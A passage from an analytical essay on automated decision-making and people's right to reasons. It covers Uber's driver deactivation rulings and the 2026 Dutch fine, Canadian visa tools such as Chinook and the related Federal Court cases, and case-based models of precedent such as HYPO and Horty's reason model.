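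On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for three of the four. The court expected Uber to show what its employees had contributed, and Uber could not. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports the court's finding that nothing showed the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no example of the team talking to a driver after a first warning and block, and using that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

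The fourth driver lost. Uber said, without dispute, that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court accepted that a person had probably been involved. The court also rejected the driver's claim to information about the software's logic, although the software had presumably raised the suspicion in this case too. A company that talks to a driver before deciding can therefore owe that driver less explanation than it owes a driver it never contacted.

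Uber had also argued that disclosure would help fraudsters and competitors. The court answered that the exception Uber relied on limits a person's right to a copy of their data and does not cover information about automated decision-making. Uber had also not argued that refusing all disclosure was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets.

Uber now had to tell the three drivers which factors had counted and how much weight each carried overall. Instead, it sent two of them more information about the staff review. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber owed them 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the union that backed the drivers, quotes the judge's remark that Uber may be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information".

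Even full compliance might not have helped the drivers much, because a driver accused of inflating a fare needs to know which trip Uber means.

### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with a wider practice. In 2020 a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The complaint had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million in 2024, for sending data outside the European Union, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later.

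The authority found a breach of Article 22 because no human intervened when Uber blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers as much about its automated decisions as Article 13 requires of a company that collects people's data. Unlike the drivers in the appeal court case, whose review seemed to change nothing, these drivers had no review before the software blocked them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, as saying that a human should have looked at the decisions first.

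Uber has appealed against the fine. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber also says the authority punished practices that the company had already changed by the time of the decision, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Uber told reporters that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. That seems more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the law, because the decision covers 2018 to 2022. No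 court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy regulators, published its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

In a newer case, the foundation WIE International has brought a collective action claiming that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. In March 2021 the District Court found that drivers had not adequately shown that ride-matching affected them significantly. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the foundation's summons, now supports the claim of a significant effect with a preliminary report by the consultancy Oxera. The report found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, losing 7,508 euros a year on average. The foundation commissioned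 the report, and no court has tested it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose Uber tells a driver that it closed her account because her average rating fell below 4.5. She can understand this reason, and a company may normally stop working with someone whose customers are dissatisfied. If software applies the threshold to everyone, the reason is also faithful and its inconsistency rate is zero. But three passengers gave her one star because the police had closed a bridge and the trip took an hour. She knows what is wrong with the decision, but Uber has told her that it is final. A clear reason helps her little unless she can put her objection to someone who can act on it.

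An employee who reviews a suspension needs to see the trip record and the rule that the driver triggered. If the file says just "fraud suspected", the employee can only agree or guess. The employee also needs to hear from the driver. Software that compares a route with the shortest one may have no record of a closed bridge, while the driver may have a photograph of it. The appeal court gave great weight to whether Uber had talked to the driver, as it had with the one who lost but not with the three who won.

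The reviewer needs enough time to read the file, and the driver needs an answer soon because she earns nothing through Uber while she waits.

The reviewer must also be able to reverse the decision and, under draft guidance that the Dutch authority published for consultation in March 2025, must do so when a case warrants it. This is hard because people tend to trust a computer's output too readily (automation bias). The EU's AI Act tries to counter this bias by requiring providers and users of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company could meet these duties and still be making an automated decision under Article 22, because the duties concern how it sets up the system, not what happens in a particular case.

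A company could test its reviewers by adding cases to their queue that it knows the software got wrong. If the reviewers confirm most of these, the review is symbolic, whatever the protocol requires. The share of decisions they reverse is a weaker test, since a low figure could also mean that the software is rarely wrong.

If an employee accepts on review that the bridge was closed, the same reason clears every driver who took that detour during the closure. Uber should then lift their suspensions too, without waiting for each of them to complain.

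### Secret signals and the cost of review

Uber's worry about fraud is partly justified. A driver who learns that the software flags detours of more than 30% can keep his just below that. But a company can describe the conduct it objects to without revealing how it detected it. A driver who is told "On 3 March you drove 14 kilometres on a trip that needed 8" knows what he has to answer but does not learn the threshold. Fraudsters could still work out the threshold by pooling such notices, and sometimes describing the conduct reveals how it was detected. If Uber tells a driver that it caught him using a particular app to fake his location, others will switch to a different app. In those cases the reviewer should still see the signal, and under the ruling in CK's case a company that wants to keep it secret has to submit it to the regulator or a court.

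The other objection to review is its cost. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 cheat, and its software catches 900 of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of the honest drivers. Then 990 of the 1,890 flagged drivers, more than half, are honest. At 40 minutes each, reviewing all the flagged drivers takes 1,260 hours, or about a month's work for eight employees. This is a real expense, but without review the wrongly flagged drivers lose earnings. Paying for the reviews also gives the platform a reason to make its software flag fewer honest people.

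The objection is weaker for ratings. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and one employee could have spent two hours on each case in little more than six weeks. Fraud is harder because there are probably many more flags, and a thief can go on using a stolen account while the case waits for a reviewer. It seems reasonable to suspend first in such cases, provided that someone looks at the file within a day or so.

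### The United Kingdom's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The EU lets companies make significant decisions by software alone only in a few cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. The UK now permits such decisions by default unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

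The law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's old practice would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK. It would probably have been unlawful, since three of the drivers in the Amsterdam case received no details and had no chance to reply. But Uber could have kept the automatic suspensions and offered a review afterwards, which is a common arrangement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies restricting solely automated decisions, and twelve of them include a right to human intervention.

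The four UK safeguards do not include a deadline, so a driver suspended on a Friday may still lose the weekend's earnings before anyone reads her objection. Review on request also helps only people who know to ask for it. A survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

The UK rules also depend on the distinction that decided the Amsterdam case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the safeguards and the right to information about the logic apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement". A company can escape both by putting an employee in the process, and critics fear that the Act therefore encourages token involvement. Ministers can define what counts as meaningful. If their definition requires only an employee's approval, a British driver could have neither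 a real review nor a right to an explanation.

The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may decide by software alone, even where a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. For platform workers, however, the EU is adding protection through its Platform Work Directive, which limits automated deactivation and which member states were still writing into national law in August 2026, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

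## Visa decisions in Canada

According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, only a person can refuse a Canadian visa. But software may sort the application before an officer opens it, and another program can offer the officer ready-made sentences for the refusal. Canadian judges have mostly examined the reasons given, whereas the Amsterdam judges in Uber's case examined what the employees had contributed.

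### What *Vavilov* asks of reasons

Their test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, except for children of foreign diplomats and certain other foreign government employees. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate because she thought the exception covered spies. The Court ruled against her because her reasons had not addressed strong legal indications that the exception applied only to people with diplomatic immunity.

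The judgment set out how courts should review agencies' decisions in general. A court normally reads the agency's reasons and asks whether the decision is justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the evidence and the law, rather than deciding the matter afresh. The reasons can be short, but they must respond to the person's main arguments, and must do so more fully when the decision affects that person severely.

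*Vavilov* also covers consistency. Agencies do not have to follow their own earlier decisions the way lower courts must follow higher ones. But the Court said people can expect agencies generally to treat like cases alike, and that outcomes should not depend merely on which official decides. An agency that departs from a longstanding practice must explain why in its reasons. This requirement is a legal form of consistency of reasons, and the agency can meet it by distinguishing the new case or defending a change of policy.

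The duty gives visa applicants limited help. It applies only if IRCC has an established practice, so two officers who treat similar students differently in the same week may not have departed from any established practice. An applicant would also have to prove the practice from other people's files, which IRCC holds. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), a Federal Court case, Afzal Raja listed other applications his lawyer had handled, with their approval dates, to show that his own had taken too long. The judge refused to consider the list, partly because the officer had never had it. A list meant to show inconsistent refusals would face the same objection. IRCC could calculate an inconsistency rate from its own records, but *Vavilov* does not require it to.

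### How software sorts and displays applications

IRCC's sorting system for visitor visas picks out routine applications, including those of some people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). It sorts the rest by complexity and passes them to officers. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the system approves the eligibility of routine applicants automatically. An officer then checks whether they are admissible, which depends on matters such as criminality, and makes the final decision. Only an officer can refuse an application, according to a June 2023 statement to Parliament reproduced by openparliament.ca.

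The system can therefore find an applicant eligible but cannot find one ineligible. This protects applicants from automatic refusal, but an officer who knows that the software treated a file as complex may look harder for problems. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, makes a similar argument about files that the department flags as high-risk. Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that she also points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application. IRCC replies that its tools operate under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. A high refusal rate among complex files would not show that the label influences officers, because those applicants may have weaker cases. The department could test for this influence by hiding the label from officers on a random sample of files and comparing the refusal rates.

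The other main tool, Chinook, is an Excel-based tool that IRCC developed in 2018 as the number of applications grew. The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) describes two of its modules. Officers use Module 3 to view applicants' details, such as age and marital status, in columns. They use Module 4 to make the decision, and it provides reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant. An officer can see several applications on one spreadsheet and complete administrative steps in batches, according to an IRCC affidavit summarised in *Chinook*, by the immigration lawyer Steven Meurrens. The public learned of the tool from court documents, according to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

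According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), Chinook uses no artificial intelligence, contains no decision-making algorithms, and neither assesses nor decides applications. Even if all of that is true, the tool can still affect refusals, because a duty to write reasons makes a careless refusal more work, and ready-made sentences remove much of that work.

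### When courts accept stock wording

Someone who applies for a visitor visa, study permit or work permit must satisfy the officer that she will leave Canada when her permission ends. Officers weigh her reasons to return home against her reasons to stay. Their notes on refusals often use the same few sentences. The Federal Court, which reviews these refusals, has upheld some and set others aside.

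The applicant in the Federal Court case *Khosravi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) was an Iranian engineer with an MBA who had left the oil and gas industry to work as a tour guide. She wanted to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management so that she could build a resort on her family's land. The officer wrote that she already had a higher qualification, that the course seemed redundant and that it was not reasonable given its cost. Justice Sébastien Grammond recognised these sentences as boilerplate that often appears in similar decisions. Guiding tours is different from running a hotel, and he thought one sentence might have been enough to explain why the officer considered the course redundant. It seemed to him from the notes that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes. He did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but he set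 the refusal aside.

The officer also failed to address Mehrara's study plan. She was a chemical engineer whose production business had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and she wanted a management degree to start another. The officer doubted the "logical progression" of her studies and career, and thought her ties to Iran were weaker because her son would travel with her. The officer did not explain why she would have less reason to return when her husband was staying in Iran. Justice Michael Battista quoted an earlier ruling that refusing someone because her child will accompany her amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member. This illustrates Schauer's point that a reason covers more than the case it decides. The court did not need to see any other file, because the officer's reason was specific enough to show whom else it would exclude.

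The officer's notes in the Federal Court's *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025) gave less explanation. Imran Ilyas, who ran an educational institution in Pakistan, wanted to visit Canada to explore setting up a business there. The officer's only specific finding was that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". The government's lawyers suggested that he should have sent documents such as an itinerary. Justice Darren Thorne replied that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but that a court cannot uphold a refusal on reasons supplied afterwards. The court took the same position in January 2026 in a Nepalese student's case, described in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*.

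In *Dhaliwal v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court upheld a work permit refusal with equally thin notes, though Justice Angus Grant called the reasons "rather boilerplate". The applicant, Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal, had a wife and daughter already in Canada. The officer wrote that Dhaliwal had no significant family ties outside Canada, that his purpose did not fit a temporary stay and that his job did not show he was financially established. Dhaliwal told the court about a father and sister in India, but he had not mentioned them in his application or, it seems, submitted the family information form.

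Neither officer had mentioned the missing document, which was a form in Dhaliwal's case and an itinerary in Ilyas's, but the judge relied on the missing form and refused to rely on the missing itinerary. The rulings are compatible because Ilyas had sent financial records and a letter about his work, which the officer needed to answer, while Dhaliwal had sent nothing about his family ties. The same stock wording can therefore be lawful for one applicant and unlawful for another, depending on whether the file contains evidence that contradicts it or calls for a reply. People without a lawyer are probably less likely to send such evidence.

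The officer who refused Raja's application addressed his specific plan instead of using stock wording. Raja wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in Georgina, Ontario, and the officer pointed out that he had no premises yet and that his sales forecasts looked high for a town of about 45,000 people. The officer also wrongly stated that he was not listed as a director of the company. The court upheld the refusal despite this mistake because the rest of the reasoning dealt with his plan.

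Winning in court does not give an applicant a visa. In all three successful cases above, the judge sent the application to a different officer, who could refuse it again with better reasons. Litigation is also slow and expensive. *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (Global News, 2026) reports that the court's immigration caseload has more than quadrupled since 2020 and that some lawyers partly blame automation. This is the lawyers' opinion, and a rise in applications or refusals could also explain much of the growth.

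Applicants now see the reasons earlier. Raja received the officer's notes only after he had gone to court, and the judge found nothing unfair in that. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) states that the department has sent the notes with most refusals of temporary visas and permits since 29 July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026. The department may remove sensitive passages. Applicants can therefore read the notes before deciding whether to sue or what to add to a new application. The notes are of little help if the officer wrote only that the applicant's purpose "is not consistent with a temporary stay", a phrase the immigration consultant Cassandra Fultz told Jagannathan she routinely sees. The phrase is also too vague for anyone to calculate its inconsistency rate.

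### Whether it matters how the reasons were produced

In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about a refused work permit, Justice Brown held that whether an officer used artificial intelligence was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to judge whether it was reasonable. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance" (quoted in BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions*). He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled the officer's input, although IRCC denies that its Chinook software uses any. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) read the ruling narrowly, arguing that a general objection to the software fails but that an applicant can still succeed by connecting the software to a particular error.

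There is a good case for Justice Brown's position, because a judge can compare written reasons with the evidence but cannot reconstruct what went on in an officer's mind. Reasons that address the evidence give the applicant something to contest, whoever or whatever first drafted them. Justice Battista added in *Mehrara* that review would become unworkable if courts also had to consider every passing note an officer made before deciding.

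The objection is that acceptable reasons may not be the ones that decided the case. *Mehrara* describes another program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which scans applications for patterns that IRCC has linked to fraud or other problems in past files. If it finds a match, a specialist officer decides whether to investigate, and the results go to the officer handling the application. That officer might distrust an applicant because of such a warning but select the ready-made sentence about weak finances, which is also true. A court reading only the refusal would find nothing wrong with it. The Californian food-assistance checker had the same weakness.

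Applicants who suspect something like this have trouble proving it. Raja's argument about Chinook failed because he had no evidence that Chinook had affected his case. Ilyas argued that no human had been involved in his decision, because the three entries in his file that day were all timed at 4:47:48 pm. The judge found no evidence for that and noted that the record included an officer's identification number. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that another 2025 ruling may point towards a requirement of "clear evidence". Mehrara's lawyers did not apply for the Chinook records, because IRCC deletes them every day.

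Justice Battista decided that the records were irrelevant to Mehrara's case because the reasons were inadequate by themselves and nobody had flagged her file as a risk. He warned that such records might be relevant in other cases, particularly where there was a warning, and that deleting them daily "may not reflect best practice". He also quoted Justice David Stratas of the Federal Court of Appeal, who wrote in an earlier case that withholding the material behind a decision raises "the spectre of immunization of decision-making".

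The objection seems stronger than the courts have so far acknowledged. Reviewing only the reasons works when carelessness shows in the text, as it did in the stock sentences in *Khosravi*. A language model could hide those signs by tailoring the wording to each file, even if no one had read the application more carefully. IRCC could store what the officer's screen displayed, any warning, and the sentences the officer selected, and produce these records when an applicant gives some reason for doubt, so judges would not have to study them in every case. Auditors could also use them to check whether officers refused applicants with a warning on their file more often than similar applicants without one.

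### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it, to publish the result and to tell people that the system is involved. The department must then give those affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached its decision. The Directive covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. It is government policy, not a statute, so a breach alone would probably not be enough to overturn a refusal.

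A department works out the impact level by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. There are four levels, and the original 2019 text graded the duty to explain as follows.

| Level | Effect on people | Explanation under the 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
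| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | A general account of common results, for example on a website |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | With every refusal |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | With every refusal |

Under the 2023 amendments to the Directive, an explanation must cover the system's role, the criteria applied to the person's data, the output, and a justification of the decision with the principal factors behind it. The Directive therefore requires both an explanation and a justification in Hadfield's sense. The government amended it again on 24 June 2025 to make systems and their effects more transparent, improve testing and monitoring, and strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

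IRCC (2022) assessed the impact of visa sorting as moderate and cited officers' ability to overturn the system's eligibility findings as a safeguard. An officer's notes need not include how the system sorted a refused applicant's file, though IRCC could argue that the notes are all the explanation she needs because the software only approves people and never refuses anyone. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple sign of whether automated sorting played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge the classification.

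Chinook may fall outside the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and to checks when they modify them significantly. Chinook is older, and although IRCC has evidently changed it, since officers' notes now refer to "Chinook 3+", the new version number doesn't show that the change was significant.

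There have been few outside checks on compliance. The visa-sorting assessment comes with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council, but IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that this review does not cover everything in the later Directive. Jagannathan reports that no independent review has examined whether the system produces uneven results. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined study permits for French-speaking Africans, whose approval rate had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor.

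*Is This Not Enough?*, a University of Toronto study that Jagannathan describes, may be the closest thing to an outside check. It compared IRCC's assessment of visa sorting with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. Applicants there used one another's results to try to work out how much money they needed in the bank or whether owning property helped. They also described delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. The assessment had rated such effects as moderate and reversible at most. The study shows that the published assessment did not answer these applicants' questions, but does not establish how common their problems are, because people who post on such forums are more likely to have had trouble than the average applicant.

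### Australia's disclosure rule

Australia has chosen a lighter duty for decisions of this kind. From 10 December 2026, amendments passed in 2024 will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies and larger businesses, to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it contributes to.

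A rule like this could have revealed Chinook before the court documents did, if displaying files and supplying reasons counts as substantially and directly related to a decision. It would also let journalists and regulators see which agencies use such programs. But the organisation writes one description for everyone, so a refused applicant could learn that a program uses her travel history, but not whether that history counted against her. She would have to rely on other laws for reasons in her own case, such as the migration statute, which requires written reasons for many visa refusals.

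## Programs that decide by precedent

Under *Vavilov*, a Canadian agency that departs from its longstanding practice has to explain why, but someone first has to notice the departure. Comparing a new decision with thousands of old files is tedious for a person, but a computer could do it easily given an exact definition of when two decisions conflict. In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law began writing programs that argue from past cases, much as lawyers do, and they later developed a definition of consistency that software can apply.

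### HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, the program that started this research, for American trade secrets law. A company can sue under that law when someone misuses its confidential information. No clear rule settles most of these disputes, so the judge weighs factors, which are facts that tend to favour one side.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, illustrate the approach with two simplified precedents and a new dispute.

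| Factor | Favours | First precedent (plaintiff won) | Second precedent (defendant won) | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information was available elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
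| Plaintiff told outsiders the secret | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new plaintiff can cite the first precedent, because she too took security measures. The defendant can distinguish it, since he deceived nobody and anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart. He can also cite the second precedent as a counterexample, because the plaintiff in that case had told outsiders the secret and lost despite the bribery. The new plaintiff can answer that the earlier one took no security measures. HYPO generated arguments like these for both sides.

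Ashley and Vincent Aleven then built CATO, which arranges factors in a hierarchy from concrete to abstract. The plaintiff could use such a hierarchy to argue that bribery and deceit are both dishonest ways of getting a secret, so the difference from the first precedent hardly matters. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson later restated the methods of both programs as argumentation schemes, which are standard patterns of argument with standard ways of attacking them.

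Such programs help an advocate more than they help an office that wants to treat like cases alike. The office needs to know which outcomes its earlier decisions rule out. Here the precedents rule out neither outcome, and both sides have an argument.

### The reason model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, worked out which new decisions past cases rule out. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012), written with Trevor Bench-Capon, connects the idea to the HYPO tradition, and Horty (2025) develops it at book length. In his reason model, a past case consists of the factors that were present, the winner, and the reason for the decision, which is one or more of the factors in the winner's favour. The case establishes that this reason outranks the factors that favoured the loser in that case. A new decision may not reverse a ranking that earlier cases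 established.

Suppose a benefits office has overpaid some people and must decide in each case whether to waive the debt or collect it. It recognises four factors. Two favour the claimant: she relied on official advice (*a*), and repayment would cause her hardship (*h*). Two favour the agency: she reported a change in her income late (*l*), and the office had already warned her about reporting (*w*). In the first case *a*, *h* and *l* were present, and the office waived the debt because of the advice:

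{*a*, *h*, *l*}, decided for the claimant on *a*, so *a* outranks *l*

The table shows what this precedent means for decisions that the agency might want to make in its own favour.

| Factors in the new case | Agency's reason for collecting | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *l* | *l* | No, because *a* already outranks *l* |
| *a*, *l*, *w* | *l* | No, for the same reason |
| *a*, *l*, *w* | *l* and *w* together | Yes, because the first claimant had received no warning |
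| *a*, *l*, *w* | *w* | Yes, for the same reason |
| *h*, *l* | *l* | Yes, because the precedent rested on advice, which is absent here |

An auditor can check any such decision by comparing two files. A decision to collect conflicts with an earlier waiver if the reason for the waiver is present in the new case and the reason for collecting was present in the old one. The absence of hardship in the first row does not matter, because the office did not rely on hardship when it waived the first debt.

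The model allows the agency to win the third case but does not require it. Whatever the office decides also becomes a precedent. If it gives both *l* and *w* as its reason for collecting, it still has not decided what happens to someone who relied on advice and had a warning but reported on time. If it gives only *w*, that person must repay as well. The broader reason commits the office in more cases, as Schauer said of reasons in general.

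A lawyer might say instead that the office had a rule, "waive the debt if the claimant relied on official advice", and that the third decision added "unless she reported late after a warning". In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty shows that the two accounts of precedent are equivalent. The lawyer may narrow the old rule, but the narrowed rule must still give the same results in the old cases. Horty prefers to think of courts as jointly building a ranking of reasons, one case at a time.

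### What the office loses by recording only outcomes

An office that does not record its reasons can still compare cases, but each decision will govern fewer later ones. Under what Horty calls the result model, a precedent governs a later case only if that case has all the factors that favoured the winner and no additional factors for the loser. The first waiver would then protect only claimants who had both advice and hardship, and nothing more than a late report against them. The claimant with *a* and *l* would lose her protection, because nobody could tell whether the office had waived the first debt for the advice, the hardship or both.

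*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a version of the reason model in which the reason for a decision includes every factor in the winner's favour. An official who dislikes being bound by precedent could exploit this by writing "because of the advice and the hardship" on every waiver. His reasons would look thorough but commit the office to very little. A supervisor could counter this by asking officials to record the fewest factors they would have thought sufficient.

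The reason model also improves on the inconsistency rate by specifying which differences between cases are relevant. An official departing from a precedent must cite a factor that is on the list, favours the other side and was absent from the earlier case. "Special circumstances" would not count because it is not on the list.

### Explaining a trained model with past cases

Prakken and Ratsma explain a trained model's outputs by using the cases it learned from as precedents. Their method needs only the training data and the model's output, which is useful when a vendor keeps the model secret. It finds a precedent with the same outcome and a minimal set of relevant differences, which are those that make the new case weaker for that outcome. The explanation is a debate that the program's side can win whatever an imaginary opponent does. The opponent points out the differences or cites a counterexample,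 and the program's side replies that other features compensate.

Suppose a model recommends waiving the debt of a woman whose case has all four factors. The program cites a claimant with *a* and *l* whose debt the office waived. The opponent objects that the woman had a warning, and the program answers that her hardship compensates for it. The explanation thus shows an official that following the recommendation means accepting that hardship outweighs a warning, which the office may never have decided.

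Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three public data sets. One describes mushrooms as edible or possibly poisonous, one records which customers left a telecom company, and one concerns admission to master's programmes. They treated each case in turn as new and all the others as possible precedents.

| | Mushrooms | Telecom customers | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
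| Cases consistent with the rest | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Cases to remove to make the data consistent | 26 | 798 | 16 |
| Average number of equally good precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases with a precedent that the opponent cannot distinguish | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

A case counts as inconsistent if another case was at least as favourable to its outcome but ended the opposite way. In the admissions data, about one case in five was inconsistent, but removing 16 of the 500 would have removed every conflict. A university or benefits office could have a senior person reread so few files.

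Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the number of equally good precedents is a problem, because choosing one of 77 or 106 is somewhat arbitrary. An institution could pick the precedent least likely to provoke an appeal, much as a lender could pick a convenient baseline when giving reasons for a credit decision.

In the telecom data, the program usually found a strong precedent for wrong answers too. In 96.9% of the cases where a trained model correctly predicted whether a customer would leave or stay, the program found a precedent that the opponent could not distinguish. It also found one in 93.5% of the cases where the model was wrong. The gap was much wider in the admissions data, at 95.1% against 68.8%. A large and inconsistent set of cases contains a precedent for almost any decision, so a person who is given only one will probably think the decision better founded than it is.

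Conflicts among precedents could serve as a warning. The best telecom model had an F1 score of 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones. Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users when a case is inconsistent. An institution could also send those cases to a person.

They did not test whether people understood the explanations, and they think an example with all 22 mushroom features needs shortening. They also mention a study in which people perceived case-based explanations as less just than other kinds, but point out that it did not measure understanding, so participants may have objected because they understood these explanations better. None of the three data sets contains decisions with recorded reasons, so the experiments used the weaker result model.

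### Arguments as a graph

Prakken and Ratsma's debates rest on a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which only the attacks between arguments matter, not what the arguments mean. A set of arguments is defensible if its members do not attack one another and if, between them, they attack every argument that attacks any of them. Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues had earlier used the theory to explain outcomes on the basis of past cases, without recording which side each feature favours. Prakken and Ratsma show that this method can give an explanation that contains no precedent. If the defendant wins by default, the method's explanation of why the plaintiff won the new trade secrets dispute consists only of that dispute.

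*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) argues that computational argumentation is the best basis for explaining legal AI, partly because people can challenge each step. Its main example is a traffic accident in which a driver with a green light hits a pedestrian crossing on red. The pedestrian's side argues that he is a child who does not understand traffic rules, and that the driver was speeding, was distracted and had time to stop. The driver's side argues that the pedestrian ran out unpredictably and that the driver reacted as well as he could.

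According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the pedestrian wins because his set contains five arguments and the driver's only four. Dung's theory does not count arguments this way, and a legal system that did would reward whoever raised more points. The driver's four arguments are not a defensible set, because none of them answers the claim that he was speeding. The two maximal defensible sets differ over whether the driver was distracted or reacted as well as he could, and only one puts him at fault. The graph is more useful when read this way, because it shows both sides which question of fact they need to settle.

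Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe a precedent as three rules, one for each party and a third that determines which of them prevails. They note that this representation cannot resolve a conflict that no earlier case has ranked. Horty's model also leaves such cases open, by design.

The survey uses invented examples and lists tests with judges as future work. It argues well that this form of explanation suits legal disputes, but it provides no evidence that people who lose a case find an argument graph easier to contest than a page of reasons.

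### Who assigns the factors

A program can compare two overpayment cases only after someone has decided which factors each contains. One official may count a hurried phone call to the office as official advice, while another may require a letter. Both may then follow the ranking and still give different answers to claimants who made the same kind of call. The nurses in Arkansas kept similar discretion when they chose between "limited" and "extensive" help.

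An omission in an old file can do as much harm. Suppose the first claimant had received a warning, but nobody recorded it because it did not matter to the waiver. The office would later collect from a claimant with *a*, *l* and *w* on the false ground that the first claimant, unlike her, had received no warning. Officials therefore need to record every factor on the list in every case, including those that did not affect the outcome.

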